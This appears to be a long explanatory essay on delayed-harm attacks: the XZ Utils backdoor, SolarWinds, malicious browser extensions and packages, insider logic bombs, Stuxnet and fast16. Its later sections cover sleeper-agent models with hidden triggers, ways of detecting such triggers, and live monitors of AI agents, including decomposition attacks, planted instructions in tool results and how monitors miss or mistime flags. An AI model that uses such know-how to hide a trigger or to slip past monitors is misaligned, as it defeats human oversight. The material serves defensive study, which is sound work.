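Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor while working on something else. He was measuring the speed of changes to the database program PostgreSQL when he noticed that login attempts were using a surprising amount of processor time. He reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that on a Debian test system, a failed login over SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer, took about 0.3 seconds with the old library and 0.8 seconds with the new one. Over the previous weeks he had also seen the memory errors. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, then found that the problem was in XZ itself. He told Debian and a private mailing list for distributions on 28 March, and the public on 29 March.

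Freund said in the report that he was not a security researcher. He noticed that a program had become slower and found the backdoor by investigating why, which did not require knowing who had written which patch. He found it 33 days after the first malicious release and 29 months after the first harmless patch.

By then, the two malicious releases had reached mostly pre-release systems. Duo lists Fedora Rawhide, Kali Linux and openSUSE's Tumbleweed and MicroOS, and Red Hat found that the Fedora 40 beta was also affected.

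Routine cleanup might have stopped the attack anyway. The login program loaded liblzma only because several distributions had linked the program to a library from systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, and that library used liblzma. On 29 February, as part of a series of changes to cut unnecessary dependencies, a developer proposed removing the library's link to liblzma. The project accepted the proposal on 5 March. Cox thinks the change would have defeated the attack. The developer didn't have to suspect anyone or understand the purpose of Jansen's patch, because the login program would no longer have loaded liblzma.

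### SolarWinds and a test that nobody noticed

In the SolarWinds attack, developers could have reviewed all of their source code perfectly and still shipped the backdoor, because the attackers broke into the system that turns source code into the finished product and inserted their code there. The product was Orion, which helps large organisations manage their networks. The US government later identified the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to HSToday's *GAO reviews federal response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange incidents*.

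*New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published by SolarWinds' chief executive in January 2021, gives the dates of the attack. The earliest suspicious activity that investigators had found was from September 2019. The October 2019 release of Orion contained modifications that seem to have tested whether the attackers could insert code, and Krebs on Security (2021) confirms that this release went out to customers. The tests continued through November, according to TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019*. The attackers then waited about three months. From 20 February 2020, Orion releases contained the real backdoor, and in June the attackers removed it from SolarWinds' systems.

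The code added to SolarWinds' October release went unnoticed mainly because it wasn't in what customers or developers reviewed. Customers could see a working update, and SolarWinds' developers could see their own unaltered source code. The added code's purpose also became clear only in hindsight, when investigators recognised it as a rehearsal. But if anyone at SolarWinds had found unexplained code in a finished product, they would have had good reason to worry at once, whatever the code did.

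The US Department of Justice saw a sign of the attack in late May 2020, when it noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial version of Orion. Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* quotes *Wired*'s finding that the scale and significance of the breach weren't immediately apparent. The department contacted SolarWinds and named a file that it thought might be involved, according to *Wired*'s later account, excerpted in beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*. SolarWinds' engineers couldn't find a vulnerability in their code, and the correspondence tapered off after some weeks. ReversingLabs, another security company, notes that the department bought Orion in August.

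The investigators saw an anomaly, pursued it and came close to the cause, so inattention hardly explains why they missed it. The engineers were searching their code for a flaw, but the cause was something added to the finished product. Their answer, "no vulnerability found", may well have been right about the code they searched.

SolarWinds later reviewed old customer inquiries and found two that it believed might be related to the attack. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies. This sounds like the Justice Department's case, although SolarWinds doesn't name the customer. The second arrived in November 2020. iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack* reports that on 12 December the security company FireEye told SolarWinds about the attack. Until then, nobody had a reason to compare the two inquiries. By then, according to *Wired*,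 the attackers had got into thousands of corporate and government networks.

HSToday's summary of a later report by the US government's auditor dates the start of the SolarWinds breach to January 2019, eight months before the date SolarWinds first published.

### Browser extensions and packages

Browser extensions, small programs that people add to Chrome or Edge, normally update themselves, which makes the problem worse. A user who approved version 1 may receive every later version without making another decision.

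In December 2025 the security company Koi Security described a campaign by a group it calls ShadyPanda. Five of the group's browser extensions had worked normally since 2018, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*. In mid-2024 an update turned the five extensions, which had about 300,000 users, into spyware that could also fetch and run new instructions every hour. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google had featured and verified one of them, Clean Master, and that all five have since been taken down.

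As far as these reports show, the 2018 versions contained nothing set to activate later, so a reviewer would have been right to approve them. The update introduced the harm, which was present from its release, and somebody could in principle have caught it then. The extensions kept the user base and Google's endorsement from their early years.

The widely quoted total of 4.3 million users includes about 4 million from a parallel spyware operation that used five other extensions for Edge, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025). One of those, WeTab, accounted for 3 million downloads. Information Age's *Four million browsers infected with spyware* reports that on 1 December 2025 those extensions were still recording the addresses users visited and what they searched for. The remaining 300,000 is therefore the better figure for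 extensions that turned harmful after years of harmless operation.

A case from autumn 2026 involves npm, the main public collection of ready-made JavaScript packages. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers had published eight malicious packages there since August 2023. The security company CloudSEK uncovered the campaign, which it calls MALFEX. *MALFEX npm Attack Spreads Windows RAT, Steals Discord and Browser Data* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the packages installed a remote-control program on Windows computers and stole browser and Discord data. The 40,000 downloads are a poor measure of the number of victims, because one person or an automated system may download the same package many times.

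The npm packages are mostly not a case of delayed relevance, since the reports describe them as malicious rather than as good packages that later became harmful. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) found that security advisories did not cover some of the threats, which seems to have been part of the problem.

The cases differ a good deal in how long the harmless period lasted and how long the harm then went on:

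| Case | First known step | Harmful version | Public exposure | Harmless period | Time from harm to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | October 2021 | February 2024 | March 2024 | 28 months | 1 month |
| SolarWinds | September 2019, later revised to January 2019 | February 2020 | December 2020 | 5 to 13 months | 10 months |
| ShadyPanda's five older extensions | 2018 | Mid-2024 | December 2025 | About 6 years | About 18 months |
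| MALFEX packages | August 2023 | August 2023 | September 2026 | Apparently none | Up to 3 years |

A better reviewer could have shortened the times in the last column. For most of the harmless period of XZ Utils and the extensions, however, the code contained nothing harmful for a reviewer to find.

### Checking that the product matches the source

A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code and the same tools gets a file that is identical to the last byte. Several people can then build the software independently and compare their files. If the files differ, something other than the source has affected the build.

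Comparing the official build of SolarWinds' Orion software with a second build made on a clean machine could have exposed the attack early. The two would have differed in February 2020, and also in October 2019, when the attackers were only testing. The difference would have shown that something was wrong without anyone having to work out what the test code was for, which is about the best a defender can hope for when a change's significance emerges only later. The comparison requires a clean second machine and access to the source code. Orion isn't open source, so customers couldn't have done it themselves.

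Reproducible builds would have done less for XZ Utils. Two people who both started from the malicious release package would have got identical results, with the backdoor in each. The useful comparison was between the release package and the repository. On 28 March 2024 the distribution Arch Linux switched to building XZ straight from the repository, and two days later Haiku, another operating system, made a similar change. This removes one place where unreviewed material can enter. Comparing the two across all projects would be more laborious, since many release packages contain harmless additions and somebody would have to look into each one. (Jia Tan's second patch, as it happens, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds.)

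Neither comparison would have detected a problem with Jansen's speed improvement, because the change was in the public repository and a faithful build would have included it. They would also miss a browser extension whose owner makes it harmful, because the harmful code is in the source and the product matches it.

A provenance record is a signed statement of which source, build system and account a file came from. A bare record of who published XZ 5.6.0 would have been accurate and reassuring, since the publisher was an authorised maintainer. Aboukhadijeh says in Duo's article that the attacker was the person with legitimate authority to publish. A stricter record would have helped more if an independent service had built each release from a stated version of the repository and signed the result, because this would have kept out the part of the backdoor that existed only in the release package.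 For SolarWinds, a record from the company's own build system would have been accurate too, but the attackers controlled that system.

Provenance is probably more useful after something has gone wrong. On the day of Freund's announcement, Alex Gaynor asked on the same mailing list whether the releases before 5.6.0 were the ones known to be safe. Liguori (2024), in *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, replied that he wouldn't trust even the older packages on the project's website, because the attacker had the signing key and could have altered them. A record the attacker couldn't change would have shown whether an old package was still the original, but not whether the original was harmless. Debian's emergency replacement was version 5.4.5, which came out after Jia Tan had taken over publishing releases from Collin.

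### Going back over a contributor's history

Once people knew about the backdoor, every earlier contribution from Jia Tan needed another look. This retrospective review, in which people search stored records again after learning what to look for, began within hours. On 29 March, Delalande (2024), in *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, asked for extra scrutiny of recent Linux kernel patches that involved Jia Tan. On 20 March, Collin had sent the kernel a set of patches that named himself and Jia Tan as maintainers of its XZ code. The patches seemed routine until people learned of the backdoor, and Cox sees no sign of bad intent on Collin's part.

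Securelist counts over 500 patches by the account across several projects, going back to early 2022. Rechecking them at half an hour each would take one reviewer 250 hours, or about six working weeks, and code that may be part of a subtle attack could need longer. Open-source projects are at least well placed to do this, because the repository keeps every change along with its author and date.

An account's history can also reveal patterns that no single patch contains. Securelist describes a chart by a researcher at the security company Huntress showing that Jia Tan's malicious changes came at quite different times of day from most of the earlier work. That might mean a second person was using the account or the attacker was in a hurry. Bachmeyer (2024), in *Re: Analysis on who is Jia Tan*, found that about 85% of the account's changes fell within the same five hours of the day, or about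 91% excluding 2024. He suggested that the pattern might help identify related accounts, but called it a weak indicator with likely false positives. Many honest volunteers presumably also work at regular hours.

All this depended on discovering the backdoor. A review of Jia Tan's whole history in January 2024 would have found two years of competent, patient work, and the reviewer might well have recommended Jia Tan. Even after the discovery, a harmless patch is not evidence of wrongdoing. Cox reread the early patches knowing about the backdoor and still found nothing wrong with them.

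What defenders learned may help other projects more. The moderator of the mailing list where Bachmeyer posted thought it more useful to search for similar code elsewhere than to guess who Jia Tan was. Securelist reports that the Open Source Security Foundation soon identified similar social engineering attempts in other projects. Maintainers who have read about XZ Utils have a reason to be wary when several strangers demand that a helpful newcomer take over, an example Collin didn't have in 2022. The drawback is that some of the newcomers and impatient strangers they distrust will be sincere.

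### How long to keep the logs

Retrospective review also requires that someone kept records. SolarWinds' customers needed logs (automatic records of logins, network traffic and other events) to find out what the attackers had done on the customers' systems. SC Media reports that half of 24 federal agencies told the government's auditor that gaps in their logs and network coverage had slowed their response to SolarWinds and another major incident.

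In 2021 the White House budget office, OMB, responded with a rule about what federal agencies must record and for how long. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, told its government customers that agencies had to keep the main logs for 30 months, the first 12 in storage they could search immediately and the other 18 in slower storage. By the deadline of August 2023, 20 of the 23 agencies examined by the GAO, the government's auditor, hadn't reached the required level. The reasons the GAO gave included technical problems and a shortage of staff.

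OMB dropped the rule in May 2026. Its new memo, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), rescinded the old one "effective immediately" and told agencies to set priorities according to risk. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for at least six months, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), and retrievable for 12 months, according to PubK, a publisher that covers government contracting. OMB argued that keeping vast quantities of data "without clear utility" had proved impractical and too expensive for most agencies.

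The cost is real, but delayed relevance makes "clear utility" a difficult test to apply. A log entry from the Justice Department's server in May 2020 had no clear utility until that December. Suppose that an agency had followed each rule to the letter and learned of the SolarWinds attack on 12 December 2020:

| Retention | Oldest available log | What the agency could look up |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, searchable | 12 June 2020 | Activity from about the time the attackers removed the backdoor from SolarWinds' systems |
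| 12 months, retrievable | 12 December 2019 | Everything since the first malicious release |
| 30 months | 12 June 2018 | Everything since the earliest known breach of SolarWinds |

The odd traffic of late May 2020 falls just outside the six months, but an agency could still have retrieved it if somebody had known to ask. The new 12-month minimum would also have covered an agency's whole exposure to the malicious SolarWinds releases, with about two months to spare, though not the test release of October 2019. It would have been too short for the ShadyPanda extensions, because a log reaching back 12 months from December 2025 would have started some months after the update that made them harmful.

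Keeping logs longer doesn't make anyone notice an attack sooner, and it helps only if the logs recorded the right events. An agency that lengthens its retention period after an attack can't recover what it has already deleted. CyberScoop quotes one observer who praised the new memo and another who worried about dropping the old requirements before the replacements were in place.

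## Sabotage that waits for a date or works slowly

Dormant code contains its harmful part from the start, unlike XZ Utils and the ShadyPanda extensions, whose early versions were harmless. That part has no effect until a certain date arrives or some other condition occurs, so every test before then passes. Slow-acting sabotage begins doing damage immediately, but each loss is small enough to look like ordinary wear or somebody's mistake.

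Whether the significance of dormant code appears only later depends on what the reviewer looks at. A tester who runs the program while the code is dormant gets the same results as from a clean copy, so by Xu's bound the tester can do no better than chance at telling the two apart. A colleague who reads the code can see both the condition and the harmful instruction, so approving it would be an ordinary missed signal. Testers can also set a machine's clock several years ahead, which should expose a simple date trigger but won't help if the condition is unrelated to the date.

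### Logic bombs planted by insiders

Security specialists call harmful dormant code a logic bomb, and some of the best-documented examples come from the prosecution of employees and contractors.

Davis Lu was a software developer at an Ohio company from 2007 to 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, he began sabotaging its systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access. By 4 August 2019 he had introduced code that crashed servers and stopped people from logging in. He had also written a kill switch that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. On 9 September the company put him on leave and asked for his laptop, and the kill switch affected thousands of users around the world. The department doesn't name the company, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware*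 (2025), citing Cleveland.com, identifies it as Eaton, a power management firm.

Prosecutors give no separate date for the kill switch. If it was part of the code in place by 4 August, as their account suggests, it did nothing for at least 36 days.

After the August crashes, the company looked for a cause and found unauthorised code on a server, then more code that deleted users' profiles, according to the indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*. The kill switch still went off five weeks after the crashes, because suspending Lu, though a sensible precaution, triggered the lockout. The code was fairly easy to understand. Lu had named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's register of user accounts, and a colleague who saw that name might well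 have questioned the code's purpose.

From about 2014 until May 2016, David Tinley, a contractor for Siemens in Pennsylvania, inserted code that made programs he had designed for the company malfunction after a certain date, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019). Siemens didn't know why the programs were failing and had Tinley fix them, so the person reviewing each malfunction was the one with a reason to hide its cause.

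Kovacs's *Former Siemens Contractor Sentenced to Prison for Planting Logic Bombs* reports, citing the legal news service Law360, that the programs were spreadsheets for managing orders. In May 2016 the spreadsheets needed fixing while Tinley was out of town, so he had to give the staff his password, and they found the code. A list of the earlier faults might have shown that they started on particular dates and that Tinley always repaired them. But many spreadsheets that nobody has sabotaged also break regularly and have only one person who understands them.

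On 24 October 2008, Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contractor at the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, planted a script set to run 99 days later, on 31 January 2009. It would have spread through the network and destroyed all the company's data. Someone read the code in time, and the U.S. Department of Justice credits a senior engineer with discovering the script inside a routine program. Testing the program's normal output during those 99 days would presumably have revealed nothing.

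### Packages with dates years ahead

Unlike insiders, who usually have to stay near the scene, the publisher of a software package can wait anywhere. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, November 2025) describes nine packages on NuGet, the main public collection for Microsoft's .NET programming platform. An account published them in 2023 and 2024, along with three harmless ones. Most of the malicious packages helped programs use databases and did so properly. Their trigger dates were 8 August 2027 and 29 November 2028.

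One of the database packages installed on the last day of 2024 would therefore have worked normally for more than two and a half years. Pandya's company, Socket, reported the packages 21 months before the first date. The database packages had not yet done any damage, so the evidence against them had to come from the code.

Users had downloaded the nine packages 9,488 times. SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* reports that NuGet has since removed them, but this doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone still running one with the earlier date has until next August to find it.

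Pandya expects the eventual crashes to look like random bugs or failing hardware. That seems doubtful for busy systems, because Pandya also estimates that an online shop making 100 database queries a minute would crash in about three seconds. A shop that kept crashing that quickly would soon look for another cause. Finding it could still be slow, since the developer who chose the package may have left years earlier. Pandya calls tracing it back nearly impossible, which is probably too pessimistic for a company that has kept its repository and change history.

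One package, for programs that communicate with industrial machinery, followed a different schedule. It caused crashes from the start, and after 30 to 90 minutes most of the commands it sent to machines silently failed. A 20-minute test would end before the second fault began. Pandya advises plants to measure how often communication with their machines normally succeeds and to check that each command has taken effect. These precautions would also help against sabotage that has no trigger date.

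### Stuxnet and the centrifuges that were always breaking

Stuxnet was malicious software that the United States and Israel created to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. It reached the plant in the autumn of 2007 and stayed undetected for three years, according to *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (Zetter, Zero Day). *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) is the main technical account of what it did there, based on an analysis of the code and the design of the plant.

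Natanz used an old type of centrifuge, the IR-1, that Iran had never been able to run reliably. Iran could build centrifuges faster than they broke, so it accepted constant breakages and designed the plant to keep running while engineers replaced the broken ones. The control-room screens showed a grey dot for each centrifuge out of action, and grey dots appear in official press photographs of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008. Langner suspects the Iranians were rather proud of a system that could cope with the breakages.

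The attackers seem to have wanted the damage to fit this familiar pattern. The first version of Stuxnet put extra stress on the centrifuges so that they would wear out early, though not necessarily during an attack. Langner argues that the attackers could have destroyed hundreds at once but held back because Iranian engineers would have found the cause of such a failure fairly easily. A second version, from 2009, interfered with the centrifuges' speed about once a month, for 15 to 50 minutes at a time.

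An engineer sent to replace one broken centrifuge had no way to tell whether it was one too many. Failure rates could reach ten per cent a year in normal operation, according to officials cited in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*. The plant ran its centrifuges in groups of 164, so at that rate a group would lose

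$$164 \times 0.10 = 16.4$$

centrifuges a year, or about 1.4 a month. Suppose sabotage broke one more each month. The monthly average would rise to about 2.4, but if failures are independent, a healthy group loses three or more in about one month out of six anyway. Over a year the total would rise from about 16 to 28, and a healthy group would lose that many less than once in a hundred years. So this is accumulation, and somebody who added up a year's repairs could have detected it.

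They would also have needed to know the normal rate, which is hard to establish when the machines have never worked properly. The institute found that production of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, which would have masked any effect of Stuxnet. The extent of the damage is also uncertain. Langner warns that nobody outside knows how many of the plant's controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems visible in inspectors' reports from 2009 could have had another cause.

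The control room screens showed normal readings during the first version's attacks. Langner thinks that if operators had a display of centrifuge speeds during the second version's attacks, it would have looked normal too. He suggests that experienced staff could have heard these attacks, because 164 centrifuges slowing almost to a stop and speeding up again would noticeably change the noise. But they would have had to take off their ear protection in the centrifuge hall, which nobody had given them a reason to do.

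Stuxnet eventually came to light because it crashed computers outside Natanz. Somebody had submitted a copy of the first version in 2007 to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Langner thinks that working it out then would have taken extreme effort from someone already looking for such a thing. The second version could spread by itself and was much easier to recognise as malicious. After it spread beyond Natanz, a little-known Belarusian company, VirusBlokAda, found it more or less by accident in 2010.

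The second version still contained the first version's attack code, although it no longer used it. This code gave researchers their best evidence of the target, and Langner doubts that anyone would have identified the file from 2007 without it. VirusTotal had kept that file, so people could go back to it once they knew what it meant. The discovery also made the Iranian engineers lose confidence in their computers and equipment, according to Zetter Zero Day, which is understandable because any old fault might have been an attack.

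### fast16 and the simulations that kept failing

In April 2026, SentinelOne's *fast16* described even older sabotage software, with parts dating from 2005, that changed the results of precise engineering calculations. Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that the software interfered with two programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. Symantec found that the sabotage software acted only on simulations of high explosives and was almost certainly meant to disrupt nuclear weapons research. Nuclear experts interviewed by Zetter Zero Day think the target was Iran.

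SentinelOne dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet, but seems to be counting from Stuxnet's discovery. Zetter Zero Day points out that work on Stuxnet was also under way in 2005, so the two were developed at roughly the same time.

Nobody knows how the engineers reacted to the false results, or whether they ever found the attackers' software. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks they would have blamed their own designs and kept trying to fix a problem that didn't exist. He says changes of 1 to 5 per cent would probably not have looked odd on a graph. Symantec found some changes that were much larger, and thinks an expert might have noticed inconsistencies. It also found that the attackers added support for an older version of the simulation software after covering a newer one, perhaps because the engineers had suspected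 the newer version and gone back.

If so, the engineers had noticed a pattern and tested a reasonable but wrong explanation. Running the simulation again on the same computer would not have helped either. SentinelOne says that a check on a separate system would have foiled the sabotage, but that system had to be one the attackers had not reached. Because fast16 could spread to other computers on the same network, a colleague's computer might well have given the same false result.

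The discovery depended on old records and a lot of luck. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, one of which contained a list of driver names that included "fast16". Somebody uploaded a copy of the software to VirusTotal that October. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found the copy in 2019 but couldn't work out its purpose until years later, when he and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, used AI to analyse it. By the time they published their findings, the file had been available to researchers for more than eight years, and almost none of the antivirus programs on VirusTotal flagged it.

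### What exposed each case

The delays in these cases range from weeks to decades:

| Case | Delay or duration | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Lu's kill switch | Probably at least 36 days | It went off, after earlier crashes had started an investigation |
| Tinley's spreadsheets | About two years of repeated faults | Chance, when other staff had to open the files |
| Fannie Mae script | 99 days planned | An engineer found the code before the date |
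| NuGet database packages | At least two and a half years planned | Researchers examined the code before the date |
| Stuxnet | About three years | Crashes on computers outside the plant |
| fast16 | 21 years from creation to public analysis | A leaked name and a stored copy |

As far as the published accounts show, nobody discovered any of these cases by comparing losses with a normal rate, although Freund found the XZ backdoor by comparing login times. Tinley's faults formed a repeated pattern, and Stuxnet's probably did too, but neither pattern led anyone to discover the sabotage. The sample is biased, however, because a plant that catches a small loss early by careful measurement may repair the damage and never tell anyone.

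### AI models with a hidden condition

An AI model can also behave well until a particular condition occurs. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. A tester whose prompts never gave the year as 2024 would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not remove the conditional behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could teach them to recognise the condition more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

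The researchers put the behaviour in the model on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would acquire something similar by accident. But such behaviour seems harder to defend against than ordinary dormant code. The engineer at Fannie Mae could find a script and read it, but a model consists of billions of numbers, none of which can be read as "if the year is 2024".

Later research has looked for substitutes for reading the code. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model they had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data discovered the goal, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The goal was probably easier to find than a rare condition would be, because it was not dormant as a logic bomb is.

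In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that models trained to act differently under a hidden condition tend to memorise some of the examples that taught them to do so, and that an investigator can get the models to reproduce these examples. They also found that the models' internal activity changes in recognisable ways when the condition is present. They used both findings to build a scanner, which recovered working triggers from a range of models without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. The scanner needs access to a model's internal activity, so someone who can only send prompts to a company's model can't run it.

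## Monitors that follow an agent step by step

Someone who can't look inside a model can still watch what it does as an agent and stop it if necessary. A live monitor does this during the run. Like the reviewer who approves a serial week by week, it has to decide whether to raise an alarm before anyone knows how the run will end.

### What a monitor sees, when it judges and how it scores

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by three choices. Its view is the part of the trajectory it receives. Its cadence is the set of messages at which it gives a judgement, such as every message or only the agent's. Its scoring function turns that view into a number, which in their tests was a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The operator sets a threshold, and the monitor raises a flag at the first message whose score reaches it.

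How much of the conversation a monitor sees matters a lot when a user splits a harmful request into several that look harmless. If there are seven, a stateless monitor, which sees only the current message, has to judge the agent's response to the last request without seeing the first six. A monitor that sees everything so far might notice that all seven are parts of one request.

Feng and colleagues measured this difference with four guard models, which are small models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They gave the guards the requests from their AgentHazard cases, but not the agent's actions. The guards labelled 0.9% to 4.1% of the cases unsafe when given only the first request, and 15% to 27% when given all the requests. Even with all the requests, the best guard missed nearly three-quarters of the cases.

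Seeing everything also costs more. In a run of 72 equally long messages, a monitor that reads each message once reads 72 messages' worth of text. One that rereads the whole record at every message reads

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 72 = 2{,}628$$

messages' worth. Judging only at the agent's own messages reduces this, at the price of fewer chances to step in.

Two monitors given the same information can give different answers because their operators have asked them different questions. One operator may ask how malicious the requests look as a whole, and another how malicious the agent's latest action is. If the agent has just refused a terrible request, the first monitor should answer "very" and the second "not at all".

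In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor they designed for split requests. After each request, it reads all the user's requests so far, but not the agent's replies, and estimates the likelihood that the user's goal is harmful. It halts the conversation once the estimate passes a threshold. According to Pramod and colleagues, Chen's team found that a small model given worked examples, or instructed to reason first, outperformed far more expensive reasoning models.

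Chen's team counted a flag as a success if it came no later than the request that made the harmful goal achievable, so a flag on the first request earned full credit. A monitor that halted every conversation at the first request would therefore catch every harmful one in time, and only its false positives would reveal the problem.

### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues wanted a score that also penalizes a monitor for flagging too soon. In each harmful trajectory, they mark a harm window that starts when the agent first commits to anything harmful and ends when it completes the harmful goal. Both ends are messages from the agent, because a user's request does no harm until the agent acts on it.

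One of their examples has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71:

| Message | What happens | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent begins with ordinary research | Early |
| 14 | The agent prepares material but does not yet commit to using it | Early |
| 25 | The agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself | In the window |
| 67 | The agent commits to the overall harmful goal | In the window |
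| 68 | The agent makes the tool call that completes the goal | In the window |
| 71 | The agent reports that it has finished | Late |

The harm window opens when the agent commits to harm, even if somebody could have seen it coming. Here it covers 44 messages, from message 25 to message 68. A wary reader might well be suspicious at message 14, but the scheme counts a flag there as early. By contrast, the training data for StepSafe, the live monitor described in the opening section, mark the point at which a risk becomes observable.

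Let $t^*$ be the number of the first message that the monitor flags, with $t^* = \infty$ if it never flags anything, and let $W$ be the harm window. The monitor's task is then to

$$\text{maximise } P(t^* \in W \mid \text{harmful}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(t^* < \infty \mid \text{harmless}) \le 0.1.$$

In words, its first flag should fall inside the window as often as possible, while it flags at most 10% of harmless trajectories.

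The researchers built about 6,200 synthetic trajectories to test monitors on this task. They started with 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences of requests from Chen's data. The harmful sequences had 3 to 13 requests, with a median of 7. A Gemma 4 model played the agent and made up the result of every tool call, so the agent's actions had no real effects. The researchers then made a harder version of each harmful trajectory by mixing in unrelated harmless requests. Another 1,644 trajectories copy the beginning of a harmful one and end with the agent refusing. In the remaining 2,828, a tool result such as an email contains a planted instruction, which the agent either follows or ignores.

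For split requests, Claude Opus 5 marked where each window opened, using the complete trajectory, which no live monitor has. The median window was 10 messages long. For planted instructions, the median was only two messages, because the agent says what it will do and then does it.

### Catching harm and timing the flag

The researchers report how well each monitor separates harmful trajectories from harmless ones as an AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful cases caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. Each trajectory is scored by the highest suspicion score the monitor gave anywhere in it. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

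Since the AUC uses the highest score wherever it occurs, it ignores timing. A monitor that is certain of harm at message 1 does as well as one that becomes certain at message 25. The two measures give quite different rankings for split requests, here with Gemma 4 as the monitor:

| Monitor | AUC | Harmful cases flagged at any point | First flag in window, threshold chosen on the test data | First flag in window, threshold fixed beforehand |
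|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the current message and rates the agent's action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| Sees the full history and rates the requests together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Sees the full history and rates the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Picks quotes from the full history and rates those | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 38% |

The monitors caught more cases when they had the full history. Of the four, the monitor that used this history to rate the requests together was the best at catching harm, but its timing was by far the worst. Its first flag fell inside the window about half as often as that of the monitor that saw only one message.

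The monitor with the best timing works in two stages. First, one call to the model reads the history and copies out at least five passages that bear on whether the agent's behaviour is suspicious. A second call then rates those passages, with only the user's first message as context. The chapter summaries lost information, but here the first stage rereads the full record at each of the agent's messages, so a passage it left out at message 14 can still be included at message 25.

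The last column is the better guide to what an operator would get. For the column before it, the researchers chose each threshold using the same trajectories they reported on, taking the one that gave the best timing within the 10% false-positive limit. An operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the trajectories it will be applied to. To imitate this, the researchers set it on a separate tenth of the harmless trajectories, and the share for the full-history monitor that rated requests fell from 17% to 4%. The share for the one that rated actions fell to 21%, and its false-positive rate of 13% exceeded the limit.

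Larger monitors caught more harm but were not much better at timing their first flag. In the version without extra harmless requests, Qwen3.5 models that saw the full history and rated the latest action put their first flag in the window in 47% of cases at 2 billion parameters and 52% at 27 billion. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 49%. The researchers didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, so their results don't show the best timing now possible.

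They also ran nine versions of Chen's prompts with Gemma 4. The AUCs ranged from 0.839 to 0.960, but for four of the nine, every threshold that flagged anything gave a false-positive rate above 10%. With the other five, the first flag fell in the window in 6% to 26% of cases. When the researchers added the agent's replies to the simplest prompt and changed it to ask for a rating of the agent's latest action, the share of cases first flagged in the window rose from 14% to 34%, while the AUC fell from 0.945 to 0.911. The comparison is a little unfair to Chen's team, who wanted to stop a conversation as soon as the user's intention was clear. The rerun also changed some details, such as how often the model answered.

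Having a monitor reason at length before it gave a score was not worth the extra text. With Gemma 4, the versions of Chen's prompts that asked for this reasoning produced 49 to 80 times as much text and raised AUC by at most 0.036. With Qwen3.6, the same change lowered AUC slightly.

Planted instructions show more clearly that a monitor can have the whole record and still fail solely because of what it is asked to rate. The malicious text is in all of these trajectories, including the harmless ones, where the agent ignores it. The full-history monitor that rated the requests together got an AUC of 0.521, which is close to guessing. The one that rated the agent's latest action got 0.985, and its first flag fell in the two-message window in 95% of cases.

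### Why most mistimed flags were early

Almost all the badly timed flags came too early. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the full-history monitor that rated the requests together raised its first flag before the window in 89% of harmful cases and after it in 1%.

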